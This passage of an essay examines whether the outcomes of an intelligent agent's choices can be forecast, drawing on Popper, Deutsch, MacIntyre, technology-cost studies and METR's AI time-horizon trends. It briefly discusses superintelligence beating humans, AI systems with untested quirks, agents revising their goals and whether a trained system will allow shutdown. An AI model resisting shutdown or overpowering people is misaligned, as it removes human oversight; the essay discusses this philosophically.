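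Yet we can easily prove how wide the pattern will be. The white cell just beyond the left end has a black cell on its right and none on its left, so only the lower condition holds. The white cell just beyond the right end has a black cell on its left, so only the upper condition holds. Both cells therefore turn black, while white cells further out stay white. The pattern grows by one cell at each end on every step, so after $n$ steps it is $2n + 1$ cells wide. After a billion steps it will be 2,000,000,001 cells wide, whatever happens in the middle. Wolfram expects irreducible systems to contain pockets of predictable behaviour like this.

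Irreducibility therefore doesn't rule out every outcome forecast, but a forecast isn't easy just because it leaves out the details. The middle cell can only be black or white, yet predicting which is still hard. We can predict the width because we know how the rule works at the edges. To predict the result of an agent's choices, we would need similar knowledge about the agent, such as that it chooses its actions to reach a particular goal.

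In *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, one listener says Wolfram raised a real problem when he talked about small accidental quirks in machine learning algorithms that could lead to unwanted behaviour later. A system might pursue its goal in every test and still have a quirk that makes it do something else in a situation nobody tested. A proof about all of its possible actions would cover that situation too, but the builder would have to prove it for the algorithm that training produced, with all its quirks.

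## Popper's argument that the growth of knowledge cannot be predicted

The friend in the airport example drives on roads that already exist. An agent might also reach its goal by discovering something nobody knows yet, such as a new source of energy, and a forecaster can't look that up in advance. Karl Popper thought this made much of the future unpredictable, however clever the forecaster.

Popper was attacking historicism, his name for the view that social science should predict the course of history from its laws or trends. He had Marxism mainly in mind, since many Marxists claimed to know from the laws of economics that socialism would replace capitalism. He first published *The Poverty of Historicism* as articles in 1944 and 1945, when he thought he had shown only that historicism was a poor method. In the preface to the 1957 book, he claimed to have refuted it by logic alone. His argument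 has five statements:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no science of history that makes predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. Historicists aim at such a science, so their aim is mistaken and historicism fails.

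Popper thought that even people who regard ideas as by-products of material conditions would have to accept that knowledge influences history. He said the decisive step in his argument was the claim that nobody can predict how knowledge will grow.

Popper said his argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. Social scientists can still test their theories by predicting what will happen under stated conditions. One of his examples is that a country can't introduce tariffs on farm produce and reduce the cost of living at the same time.

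Some readers have taken the argument much further than Popper did. In a 2005 notice that Routledge quotes on its page for the book, Samuel Brittan wrote that it "puts paid to all attempts at futurology". That would rule out forecasting next century's eclipses, a kind of prediction Popper accepted.

### Laws and trends

Popper rejected the historicists' argument that sociologists should be able to predict revolutions because astronomers can predict eclipses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes his reply that a scientific law supports only conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will happen". To predict an eclipse outright, astronomers combine the law of gravitation with the present positions and speeds of the Sun, Earth and Moon. They can do this centuries ahead because the solar system is isolated by empty space and its motions repeat. Popper thought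 such systems were rare and that modern society was not one of them.

A law holds everywhere and always, while a trend occurs in a particular place over a particular period. London's population grew from about one million in 1801 to more than eight and a half million in 1939. It then fell for about forty years, so someone who had treated the growth as a law would have wrongly expected it to continue.

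Popper didn't deny that trends exist or that people can explain them. In a passage quoted by Farnam Street, he says that a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. Jordan (1963) explains in *Philosophy and Ideology* that this makes trends hard to extrapolate, because we rarely know all the conditions a trend depends on and so can't say how long it will last. The further ahead we look, the more likely it is that one of those conditions will have changed.

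Masrani's *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion* uses the distinction to criticise people who forecast humanity's distant future. One of his examples is *The Population Bomb*, a 1968 book that predicted mass famines in the 1970s. Critics blamed its failure on the assumption that population would keep growing exponentially while technology and society stayed the same. Plant breeders and farmers were greatly increasing wheat and rice harvests at the time. The forecast therefore failed partly because knowledge grew, which Popper argued cannot be predicted.

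Masrani thinks climate forecasts are sounder because they rest on physical laws. This is true of conditional forecasts, which give the expected warming for a given amount of carbon dioxide in the air. But the amount in 2100 depends on what people burn, and so partly on inventions nobody has made yet. Climate scientists therefore publish separate forecasts for several levels of emissions. A forecast that combines laws with trends is only as reliable as the weaker of the two.

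The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Hudelson's 1980 argument that Popper never showed that laws of social development are impossible, and that Marx didn't confuse laws with trends, as Popper claimed he did. If someone found such a law, Popper couldn't reject it by distinguishing laws from trends. He would need his other argument, that the growth of knowledge can't be predicted.

### Why a predictor cannot get ahead of itself

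In the preface, Popper supports the decisive step by arguing that if knowledge really grows, we can't know today what we will only find out tomorrow. The blogger naimisha_forest points out in *Can we predict the future course of history?* that Popper accepted this was not a logical proof. Popper said he had a proof elsewhere that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

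Popper had published versions of the proof in two papers in 1950, and he gave it at length in *The Open Universe*, a book he wrote in the 1950s but did not publish until 1982. He credited the technique to a personal communication from Alan Turing in about 1950. A simplified version, about a calculating machine, gives the idea:

1. The machine finds answers by calculating, and every step takes time, including the steps in which it writes the answer out.
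2. At noon, someone gives it a full description of itself and asks for a complete account of everything it will have written by one o'clock.
3. The machine spends the next hour on this question, so the account has to cover the work of producing the account.
4. Suppose it finishes at ten to one. Everything it has written by one o'clock includes the account and the working that led to it. The account would therefore have to contain a full copy of itself and a full copy of the working too.
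5. No text can contain a full copy of itself with something else added, because it would have to be longer than itself.
6. So the machine can't finish a correct account before one o'clock. By the time it could finish, it would be describing the past.

These steps do not depend on the machine's speed. A faster machine would write more in the hour and so have more to describe.

Popper extended the result from one predictor to a society of them. We can treat all the world's scientists and computers, with everything they tell one another, as one large predictor. One scientist may well foresee what another will discover, but then the first scientist has already discovered it. The society as a whole can't have a complete account of its future results before it reaches them. Popper concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future states of knowledge.

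Takacs argues that even an agent whose every act follows from fixed laws can't predict its own future states, and traces the argument to Popper's 1950 papers and Kurt Gödel's work in logic. The physicist David Wolpert has proved a more general result with a variant of the liar's paradox. Suppose a machine has to answer yes or no to the question "Will your answer to this question be no?" Either answer is wrong, because "yes" means that it will answer no, and "no" means that it won't. According to Scientific American, Wolpert's result assumes almost nothing about the laws of physics and holds however much computing power the machine has, but the machine has to be part of the universe it makes predictions about.

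Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, criticises a related puzzle in which someone learns what a predictor expects and does the opposite. He thinks it shows only that nobody can predict something while also acting to make the prediction false. Scientists who forecast progress in their field are not usually trying to prove themselves wrong. And as with Rice's theorem, machines can still answer many questions despite a proof that no machine can answer every one.

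### How much the proof leaves open

Popper's proof concerns a complete account of future results, which people rarely need. Someone about to multiply 4,379 by 8,512 on paper doesn't yet know that the answer is 37,274,048. But they can already make an outcome forecast about their own future result that is certain to be right: it will be even, because 8,512 is even, and it will lie between 32 million (4,000 × 8,000) and 45 million (5,000 × 9,000).

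Popper's proof shows that we can't know all of tomorrow's results today, but it doesn't rule out knowing some of their features or assigning probabilities to the rest.

Popper's argument also does not apply to someone outside the group whose knowledge is growing. A teacher can predict that her pupils will know Pythagoras' theorem by the end of term, and can state the theorem in advance, because she already knows it. Popper's argument about a society's knowledge therefore depends on who belongs to the society and what they tell one another.

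### Predicting the wheel

Alasdair MacIntyre turned Popper's argument into a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, spokes, a hub and perhaps an axle, and in doing so invents the wheel. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict an invention that depends on a radically new concept, because stating the prediction would require already having the concept.

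The forecaster's mistake was to be so specific. A person who had never imagined a wheel could have predicted a wider class of outcomes, such as that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads. They could even have had good evidence for this prediction, if they had seen people improve their sledges.

The story is also convincing because a description of a wheel is nearly enough to make one. Most inventions require much more knowledge to build than to describe. As David Gordon notes in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, some people at the beginning of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build a set. MacIntyre's argument didn't apply to them because they already had the concept, but they lacked most of the knowledge that engineers would later need.

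In other cases, existing concepts describe a discovery almost completely before anyone makes it. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier separately attributed irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to the pull of an unseen planet and calculated where that planet should be. In 1846 Johann Galle looked there and found Neptune. Astronomers who trusted Newton's theory could reasonably have predicted what they would soon see through their telescopes, even if, as a defender of Popper could say, the knowledge already existed once the calculations were finished and Galle only checked it.

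Le Verrier later tried the same method on Mercury, whose orbit also differed slightly from the calculations. He predicted another planet. Astronomers named it Vulcan and searched for it for many years, but it did not exist. Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with a new theory of gravity, which nobody in Le Verrier's time could have described. Before the searches, the two predictions looked much alike, so a forecaster would have struggled to tell which problem needed a new planet and which needed a new theory.

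### The critics

Gordon rejects the short argument altogether. He says Popper defined future knowledge as what people will know but don't know yet. It follows that we don't know any of it now, but this doesn't show what people will believe in a hundred years or how much of it we could predict. Gordon compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know an answer they don't know. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any questions the students can't answer.

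The objection works against the short argument but not against the proof about self-prediction, which doesn't rely on a definition of future knowledge. It also makes little practical difference, because Gordon accepts that people will keep making discoveries that nobody expected and denies only that logic can establish this.

Rescher (2012) also starts from the fact that some knowledge lasts. People in the future will still know that Caesar crossed the Rubicon, so we already know part of what they will know. He thinks we can predict that somebody will make a certain discovery, but that we cannot know what they will find until they make it.

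Gordon also argues that Popper's conclusion doesn't refute Marxism. Even if we can't know everything important about the future, we might still know one thing, such as that capitalism will end. Popper's defenders can reply that we would first have to know that no future discovery will save capitalism, and we can't check discoveries nobody has made.

This reply is stronger in some cases than in others. The number of people aged thirty in 2050 can't be greater than the number of babies born about thirty years earlier, whatever doctors discover in between. A new disease or weapon could make it much smaller, so the births set only an upper limit. No similar fact sets an upper or lower limit on how long capitalism will last, because new technology could affect almost every part of an economy.

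Peter Urbach concluded in a 1978 article that none of Popper's arguments against historicism is valid. The step from knowledge to history is certainly open to attack. Knowledge can strongly influence history without influencing every part of it, so even if nobody can predict how knowledge will grow, it follows only that nobody can predict the parts of history that depend on that growth. Popper concedes this when he limits his argument, but his third statement, taken alone, leaves the limit out.

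A 2004 article in *Synthese* defended Popper's argument against some of its critics, but also claimed that the argument rests on a weak form of historicism. To reach a conclusion about the future, Popper has to assume that knowledge will keep growing and influencing events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this extremely likely, based on history so far, but that is a forecast from a trend. Anyone who uses Popper's argument therefore has to accept at least one such forecast, and needs a reason to reject others like it.

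The philosopher Anders Sandberg (2021) also looked for a middle position in *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society. He considered where Popper's critique goes too far and which long-range forecasts people could test.

### Content, date, rate and effects

Popper's argument applies mainly to forecasts of what someone will discover. Other forecasts are about when they will discover it, how fast a field will progress, or what effects the discovery will have. Much of the disagreement comes from not distinguishing between these kinds of forecast.

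A medical researcher may know that a trial's results will arrive on 1 March, and how precisely they will measure a drug's effect, but not whether the drug works. So we can know the date of a discovery without knowing its content. The date is much harder to predict when the research has no timetable. In a 1933 speech, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed talk of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". He understood the field as well as anyone, but he didn't have the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Leo Szilard thought of it soon after reading a report of the speech, and the first reactor ran nine years later.

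H. G. Wells did better at predicting the effects. His 1914 novel *The World Set Free* describes atomic bombs that destroy cities, though he knew nothing of chain reactions and imagined bombs that would keep exploding for days. Physicists already knew that atoms contain a great deal of energy, and he reasoned from that. One success among his many predictions is weak evidence of a reliable method, but it shows that someone can foresee what an invention will do before anyone knows how to make it.

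Effects are easiest to predict when we describe a discovery by its purpose. A cure for malaria would save lives, whatever the cure turned out to be. Side effects are harder to predict. In 1920 someone could have predicted that a safe gas for refrigerators would help to put a fridge in every kitchen, but not that the gases chemists chose, chlorofluorocarbons, would damage the ozone layer. That damage depended on the chemistry of those gases, and scientists only recognised the danger in the 1970s.

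Popper's argument is strong against anyone who claims to know the general course of history, because the side effects of new inventions can matter as much as their intended effects, which may be easier to foresee.

### How well people have predicted costs

Researchers can test forecasts of the rate of progress against historical records. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected the costs and production levels of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy equipment. They fitted several formulas to the data up to a given year, compared each formula's predictions with what happened afterwards, and repeated this for other years.

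Two of the formulas did especially well. The first is a general version of Moore's law, in which cost $C$ falls by the same percentage every year. The second is Wright's law, in which it falls by the same percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. With $t$ for time and $x$ for the total number made, they are

$$C = A\,e^{-rt} \qquad \text{and} \qquad C = B\,x^{-w},$$

where $A$, $B$, $r$ and $w$ are constants that differ between technologies. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, for example, then three doublings cut it to 51% of its starting value ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$).

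Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The results were similar because production tended to grow exponentially, so the total number made doubled at fairly regular intervals, which makes the two formulas give nearly the same predictions.

Wright's law looks more like the conditional predictions that Popper approved of: if total production doubles, the cost per unit will fall by a certain percentage. But it isn't a law in his sense, because the percentage has to come from each technology's history. And since production rose over time, it's hard to tell from the data whether making more units causes the fall in cost.

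Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. In the simplest version of their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a steady average amount plus a random amount, whose typical size is $K$. A forecaster estimates the average from $m$ past yearly changes and uses it to predict the cost $\tau$ years ahead. The error has two sources:

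1. The random changes in the coming years add up. Over $\tau$ years, they contribute $K^2\tau$ to the variance, the average squared error.
2. The forecaster's estimate of the average is slightly wrong, and the mistake repeats every year. It contributes $K^2\tau^2/m$.

The total is therefore

$$\text{variance} = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

They tested their method on 53 technologies by making forecasts from past data. The method described the actual forecast errors well once they allowed each year's random change to be related to the previous year's.

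To illustrate the formula, suppose a device costs $100 today and $K$ is 0.15. Suppose also that, over thirty yearly changes, the logarithm of the device's cost has fallen by an average of 0.10 a year, which means the cost has fallen by about 10% a year.

| Years ahead | Central forecast | Range with a 95% chance of being right | Chance that it costs less than today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 | $67 to $122 | 74% |
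| 5 | $61 | $30 to $123 | 92% |
| 10 | $37 | $13 to $108 | 97% |
| 20 | $14 | $2.50 to $74 | 99% |

As we look further ahead, we become less sure of the cost but more sure that it will be lower than today. At twenty years, the top of the forecast range is about thirty times the bottom, yet the device will almost certainly be cheaper than it is now. We can forecast this without knowing which improvements will bring the cost down, just as the researchers could forecast the bacteria's rising fitness without knowing the mutations.

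These percentages depend on the assumption that the average rate of improvement won't change, which is the assumption Popper warned about. If engineers run out of improvements in year six, the chances in the lower rows are wrong, and no one could tell this in advance from the thirty years of past data. The technologies in these studies may also be unusually predictable, since people are more likely to keep long records of products that succeed. Still, if progress were as unpredictable as the broadest reading of Popper implies, such forecasts should have failed much more often.

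### When the rate itself changes

A trend in AI shows how quickly the average can change. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the system completes half the time. METR reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that progress might have sped up in 2024.

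Later estimates gave shorter doubling times. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated a little over four months, using METR's stricter measure, which is based on tasks that systems complete 80% of the time.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading system in February 2025, had a time horizon of about one hour. At the original rate of one doubling every seven months, the best systems should have reached about 3.3 hours a year later. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The forecast was too low by a factor of more than three, though the measurement is uncertain because METR has few tasks that long. A doubling time of four months would have given 8 hours, and one of 89 days about 17, but METR and the institute calculated these doubling times using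 later data, so they don't count as successful forecasts.

Someone who relied on the trend in March 2025 would have correctly predicted that AI systems would soon complete longer tasks, and would have done better than someone who refused to forecast because nobody could foresee the next discoveries. But within a year they would have been wrong about the rate, because the trend sped up. Critics of trends usually warn about the opposite error, that a trend may stop.

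A small change in the rate makes a large difference over a longer period. Starting from one hour, five years of doubling every seven months would bring the time horizon to about 380 hours, or about nine and a half working weeks. Doubling every four months would bring it to about 33,000 hours, or more than sixteen working years. Both forecasts assume that the rate stays constant for all five years, but METR's original rate didn't last a year.

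Even a correct forecast of the rate would have left most of the effects unknown. Someone who knew in early 2025 that AI systems would complete twelve-hour tasks a year later would still have had little reason to expect the attack on Hugging Face.

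## Popper's argument turned against forecasts about superintelligence

A superintelligence would presumably make discoveries, and what it did next would depend on them. Some of Popper's followers conclude that nobody can foresee the results of its choices, even in outline. Their objection has five steps:

1. A superintelligence will choose its actions using knowledge that it has yet to create.
2. Nobody can foresee the content of knowledge that doesn't exist yet.
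3. Therefore nobody can foresee those actions.
4. The results depend on the actions.
5. Therefore nobody can foresee the results.

Step 1 is probably true of many of a superintelligence's actions, though not all, since superhuman chess programs often win with familiar strategies. If we also accept step 2, we get something close to Vinge's principle by a different route. But the forecast that Kasparov will win shows that step 5 doesn't follow from steps 3 and 4. A critic therefore needs a reason to think that new knowledge upsets forecasts of results in a way that new chess moves don't.

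### Prediction and prophecy

The physicist David Deutsch tried to give such a reason in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which claims to know things that depend on knowledge nobody has created yet. A good explanation, in his sense, is hard to vary while still accounting for the same facts. The tilt of the Earth's axis explains winter, and it also implies that Australia has summer in January. A myth in which a goddess's grief causes winter is easy to vary, because it would explain winter just as well with anger instead of grief, or a giant instead of the goddess.

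In *Against Bayesianism*, Walker asked Deutsch why the future of civilisation is unpredictable in principle. Deutsch answered with an example from his book. Anyone forecasting energy production in 1900 would have left out nuclear power, because radioactivity was a recent discovery and nobody knew how to get useful energy from it. Deutsch said that even if somebody had magically told the forecaster about nuclear power, the forecaster might have concluded that the world would need far less coal and oil by mid-century, so carbon dioxide would not build up in the air. That would have been wrong, because the forecaster could not have foreseen an environmental movement that turned people against nuclear power.

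The second half of the example is a bigger problem for outcome forecasts than the first. Even someone who knew about the invention would have got the result wrong, because the result also depended on other people's later ideas. When we forecast a chess game, we have to allow for only one opponent, whose ideas we expect to be worse than the champion's.

Deutsch still thinks some predictions are reasonable. He thinks we can reasonably predict the orbit of Mars because human life would have to change enormously before anyone could move the planet. But people might one day learn how to move it and find a reason to do so, and he says we can't even be sure which parts of the future new knowledge will affect. For him, a prediction is a conjecture whose rivals have failed under criticism, and it may turn out to be false.

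Some forecasts about whole societies seem to meet this standard. Deutsch told Walker that he admired *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, an essay by the dissident Andrei Amalrik that appeared in English in 1970. As Deutsch remembered it, Amalrik explained why the Soviet system could not last and was only about five years out. The country formally dissolved in 1991. Amalrik was roughly right about the outcome but wrong about how it would happen, since he expected a war with China to help bring the country down, and that war never came. One success picked out afterwards doesn't establish a method. But if Amalrik's forecast was a legitimate prediction, the growth of knowledge doesn't make every large social outcome unpredictable.

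Deutsch also applied the distinction to his own work when Walker pointed out that *The Beginning of Infinity* seems to say that people will achieve immortality within a few lifetimes. Deutsch replied that if he had said people would solve the problem within a certain number of years, that was prophecy and he was wrong to write it. He was willing to defend a weaker claim, that nothing in known biology sets a fixed limit on how long people can live.

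### When Kasparov has a new idea

Deutsch applied the argument to AI in a talk in Oxford on 10 March 2011, six weeks after Yudkowsky spoke to the same group. He said that we could not make creative AIs safe by enslaving them, because we would have to foresee the ideas they might have and where those ideas would lead. He recommended bringing them into the institutions of an open society, as we do with other people.

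Readers of LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded, argued about the talk in *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*. One of them answered Deutsch with the chess argument that nobody can predict a good chess program's moves, yet we know it will win. A defender of Deutsch replied that chess programs don't create knowledge, so they can't be a counterexample. The critics then cited Kasparov instead, who does create new ideas and still predictably beats weaker players.

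The defender was right that a program that had already worked through every possible game of chess would only be looking up answers, and we would learn nothing about creativity from its victories. Real programs are harder to dismiss. In the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that commentators at first took for a mistake, and professionals have since changed their openings after studying such programs. A defender could reply that the programs have no explanation of why their moves work, but Deutsch counts the adaptations created by biological evolution as knowledge, even though evolution explains nothing. By that definition, Lenski's bacteria created knowledge, and researchers forecast their rising fitness without knowing which mutations would cause it. The objection would therefore have to be limited to knowledge that consists of explanations.

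Kasparov's ideas do include explanations, and for this case the defender argued instead that small advances in a limited field can be predictable, while large changes that depend on new types of knowledge are not. For example, a writer can predict, before she has worked out the whole plot, that she will finish her novel. A critic objected that writers sometimes abandon their books, but he was sure that Brandon Sanderson's next fantasy novel would sell well and get good reviews, though he could never have written it himself. The defender answered that people understand what kind of thing Sanderson does, and that the less we know about how someone works, the less we can usefully predict.

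By this point the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. The defender had accepted that someone who understands that a program plays chess well can expect it to win without prophesying. Both sides could agree that a forecaster needs to understand the agent. The remaining question is whether anyone understands superintelligence as well as Sanderson's readers understand him.

The size of an advance is also a poor guide to whether it will spoil a forecast. If Kasparov revolutionised chess overnight, betting on him against a beginner would be even safer. But a much smaller advance in electronics could let a friend with a chess engine send the beginner moves through a hidden earpiece, and the beginner would probably win. The earpiece breaks the forecast's assumption that both players are using only their own skill.

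### Are all minds universal?

The defender had a further argument, also taken from Deutsch. Human minds are universal, meaning we can create any idea that any thinking thing can. The first AIs with general intelligence would be universal too. They could become faster and learn more, but would improve their knowledge by the same process as people, so no mind could be as far above ours as Kasparov is above a beginner.

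One critic compared this to claiming that human legs are universal because they can run on any surface, when a gecko can run up a wall and we can't. The defender replied that we can with the right technology. The critic also cited the argument that there could be as many as $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ minds describable in a trillion bits, so any claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. But a large number of possible minds doesn't by itself make such a claim false. There are just as many trillion-bit strings that we could run as computer programs, and Turing proved that none of them solves the halting problem. The defender noted that computers are a better precedent for universality, since machines of very different designs can run the same programs.

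Even if Deutsch is right that all human minds are universal, the conclusion doesn't follow. Kasparov and the beginner are both human, so the beginner could eventually understand every idea Kasparov has, but Kasparov would still win because the game lasts only a few hours. Similarly, a home computer from 1982 with enough extra memory could in principle run the same chess engine as a modern machine, but it would lose to that machine in a timed game.

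Speed alone could make a large difference. A mind that thought a thousand times faster than a person would do nearly three years of thinking every day. This would be Vinge's weak superhumanity, which universality does not rule out. Deutsch answered in the talk that technology will speed up our own thinking in proportion, so progress won't overwhelm us. When a critic said that a computer can factor a fifteen-digit number in seconds and a person can't, Deutsch's defender similarly replied that a person can use a calculator.

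This works if people get the same aids as the AI at about the same time. Universality doesn't guarantee that they will. Whether they do depends on who builds the machines, who controls them and how easily a human brain can use them. Anyone who says that people will keep pace is making an outcome forecast about technology that nobody has invented.

### The ideas that would change the result

An outcome forecast doesn't require us to know what ideas an agent will have. It requires us to know how likely it is that somebody will have an idea that changes the result. Let $\delta$ be the probability of such an upsetting idea, and suppose that without one, the outcome $O$ fails to happen with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Then

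$$P(O) \ge (1 - \delta)(1 - \varepsilon).$$

When Kasparov plays a beginner in a supervised hall, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both tiny. If each is 1%, he wins at least 98% of the time. If $\varepsilon$ stays at 1% but $\delta$ rises to 40%, the lower bound falls to 59%.

We can use this formula without listing the possible ideas, so Popper's argument doesn't make such a forecast impossible. But we do have to estimate $\delta$, which means judging the effects of ideas that nobody has had. The main remaining objection is that we may not be able to do that.

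The agent's own discoveries about how to reach its goal shouldn't worry the forecaster much, because a competent agent will use the ones that help and ignore the rest. Other people's discoveries are more of a problem. Somebody might find a reliable way to detect or defend against a hostile AI, or might build a rival, and so upset the forecast, as the opponents of nuclear power did in Deutsch's example.

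The agent might also discover that it wants something else. Deutsch counts moral, political and aesthetic ideas as knowledge, and he expects them to grow along with science. In the talk, he said that we need not fear visiting aliens, because their morality would be better than ours. A commenter in *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future* called this incredibly naive. The problem for forecasters remains even if he is wrong about that, because an agent able to rethink anything might rethink its goal, for better or worse. Bostrom's argument that agents will protect their goals gives some reason to expect otherwise, but philosophers dispute it. Kasparov could decide halfway through a game that chess is not worth playing, but we ignore that possibility because we have seen thousands of games in which grandmasters didn't do this.

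### Climate and superintelligence

In 2021, Vaden Masrani turned Popper's argument against longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most. He thinks longtermists mistake trends for laws, for example when they believe that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was one step closer to superintelligence than GPT-2. He also calls the prediction "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" (AGI is an AI with general intelligence like a person's) completely nonsensical.

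Masrani's claim is more modest than his tone suggests. He objects to long-range forecasts of the future of the human species. He says he isn't calling all predictions equally useless, and he allows people to extrapolate a trend as long as they don't extend it arbitrarily far.

Max Daniel, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, had raised several objections to an earlier essay in the series. Popper allows conditional predictions, so Daniel asked why those weren't enough for longtermists. He also pointed out that Popper's argument makes social, economic and technological development unpredictable, yet nobody thinks we should therefore ignore climate change. He concluded that climate change and AI safety differ only in degree. He thought we can't leave out the uncertain parts, because a good forecast of the temperature in 2100 is not much use if an AI kills everyone in 2050.

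Masrani answered that climate forecasts do differ in kind from forecasts about AI, because they rest on physical laws and forecasts about AI rest only on trends. Daniel has the stronger argument about climate, since forecasts for 2100 also depend on future emissions. Masrani's distinction also doesn't apply to some of the arguments about superintelligence. It fits "We will have AGI by 2070", which extends a trend, but not "If an agent is far more capable than its opponents, and has comparable resources, it will probably beat them". That second claim could be false for other reasons, but it doesn't depend on any trend continuing, and it has the conditional form that Popper approved of.

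Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call these two kinds of claim timelines and scenarios. They found that predicted dates for AI varied widely, showed no sign of converging, and did not visibly differ between experts and non-experts. Even careful readers would have struggled to pick the right experts. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which helped to found the field, would have seemed the most reliable estimate of its time, but it was far too optimistic about how soon researchers would succeed. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who antagonised the researchers, was much more accurate about the difficulties they would face.

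Armstrong and colleagues thought Omohundro's claims about the "basic drives" of AI systems worked much better as warnings of what might happen than as statements of what must happen. Their list of predictions about AI also includes Deutsch's claim that nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge. Deutsch is also making a forecast about the growth of knowledge, though he says only what kind of knowledge we would need and not what it would contain.

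The trend Masrani made fun of has continued since he wrote. He said only that trends can stop, so this doesn't refute him, but someone who had given the trend no weight would have been badly surprised.

Masrani also has a moral worry, based on a trap that Popper said Marxism had caught him in when he was young. If communism was inevitable, anyone who resisted it was only adding to the bloodshed, so every decent person had a duty to help it along. Masrani sees the same trap in the idea that we must put aside present suffering to guide humanity safely to a superintelligent future. The comparison doesn't fit people who want to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, since they clearly don't think it is inevitable. It fits better when people argue that a superintelligence is coming anyway and that they had better be the ones to build it.

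### Shelters and typhoons

In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper distinguished prophecy, such as forecasting that a typhoon is coming, from technological prediction, such as saying how to build a shelter that will withstand one. He accepted that prophecies about things like the weather can be scientific, but he objected to prophecies about the course of history.

Mark Silcox argues in *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* that speculation about the singularity falls in a "border zone" between Popper's two kinds of prediction. The singularity would be a product of human ingenuity, like a typhoon shelter, but people also describe it as something human reason can never grasp, which makes it more like a typhoon nobody can prepare for. Silcox examines stories by Iain M. Banks and Bruce Sterling about humans living alongside superior AIs. He concludes that imagining such a life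 requires more scepticism about our understanding of our own history than even Popper allowed.

Fiction is good evidence that daily life among such minds is hard to imagine, but a forecaster may need only the outcome, as with the ending of the story Vinge couldn't write. The distinction between shelters and typhoons is more useful for sorting forecasts. "If we train the system in this way, it will let us switch it off" is about a shelter. Engineers can test it on weaker systems, though they can't be sure the result will hold for stronger ones. "Superintelligence will end human history" is about a typhoon, and nobody has the equivalent of a weather map for forecasting it.

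Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing the kind of long-range forecast that Sandberg discussed by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the model would still have held. They apply this test to Hanson's model, which uses the timing of past revolutions such as farming and industry to estimate when the next one will come. Those revolutions could easily have happened at other times, for example if there had been little coal in Europe, so the model looks fragile. Moore's law does better, because it is hard to think of a small change that would have broken it while leaving modern civilisation in place.

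The claim that much stronger players beat much weaker ones also passes this test. It would still be true if Kasparov had never learned chess, or if the bishop moved differently. It is harder to say whether the claim would hold in a conflict between people and an AI, because there has been no such conflict whose details we could vary.

### Which way ignorance cuts

Deutsch thinks prophecy tends towards pessimism because people can imagine a future problem using what they know now, but can't imagine the knowledge that will solve it. A LessWrong reader objected that this is incoherent, since anyone who knows their estimate is too pessimistic should make it more optimistic until they no longer know which way it is wrong, perhaps by leaving some probability for a solution nobody has thought of.

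The reader is right about anyone's own best estimate, though Deutsch may still be right about other people's estimates. *The Population Bomb* made the mistake he describes, and others probably have too. But knowledge we don't have yet can create problems as well as solve them, as the invention of refrigerator gases did, so we can't assume that allowing for it will always make the future look better.

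Deutsch argues that it will. Bostrom has compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn, in which most balls are white but a black one would destroy civilisation. Deutsch told Walker that the comparison is wrong because each white ball reduces the number of black ones, since fundamental knowledge protects us even from dangers we haven't discovered. He added that many past civilisations could have saved themselves with a little more knowledge, for example about hygiene or irrigation, and that none died from having too much science.

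The historical evidence is weaker than it sounds. Those civilisations couldn't build nuclear weapons or engineer viruses, so they couldn't have died from too much science even if we could. Deutsch is also relying on a trend. He may have a good explanation of why it will continue, but by Popper's argument he can't check that explanation against inventions that nobody has made.

He is more cautious about probabilities. We know the odds in Russian roulette because we know how many chambers the revolver has, but he denies that the future of civilisation is like that. He therefore rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He does accept a probability when it comes from a good explanation. For example, we can calculate the chance that something from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth, but not the chance that an object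 from much further away will.

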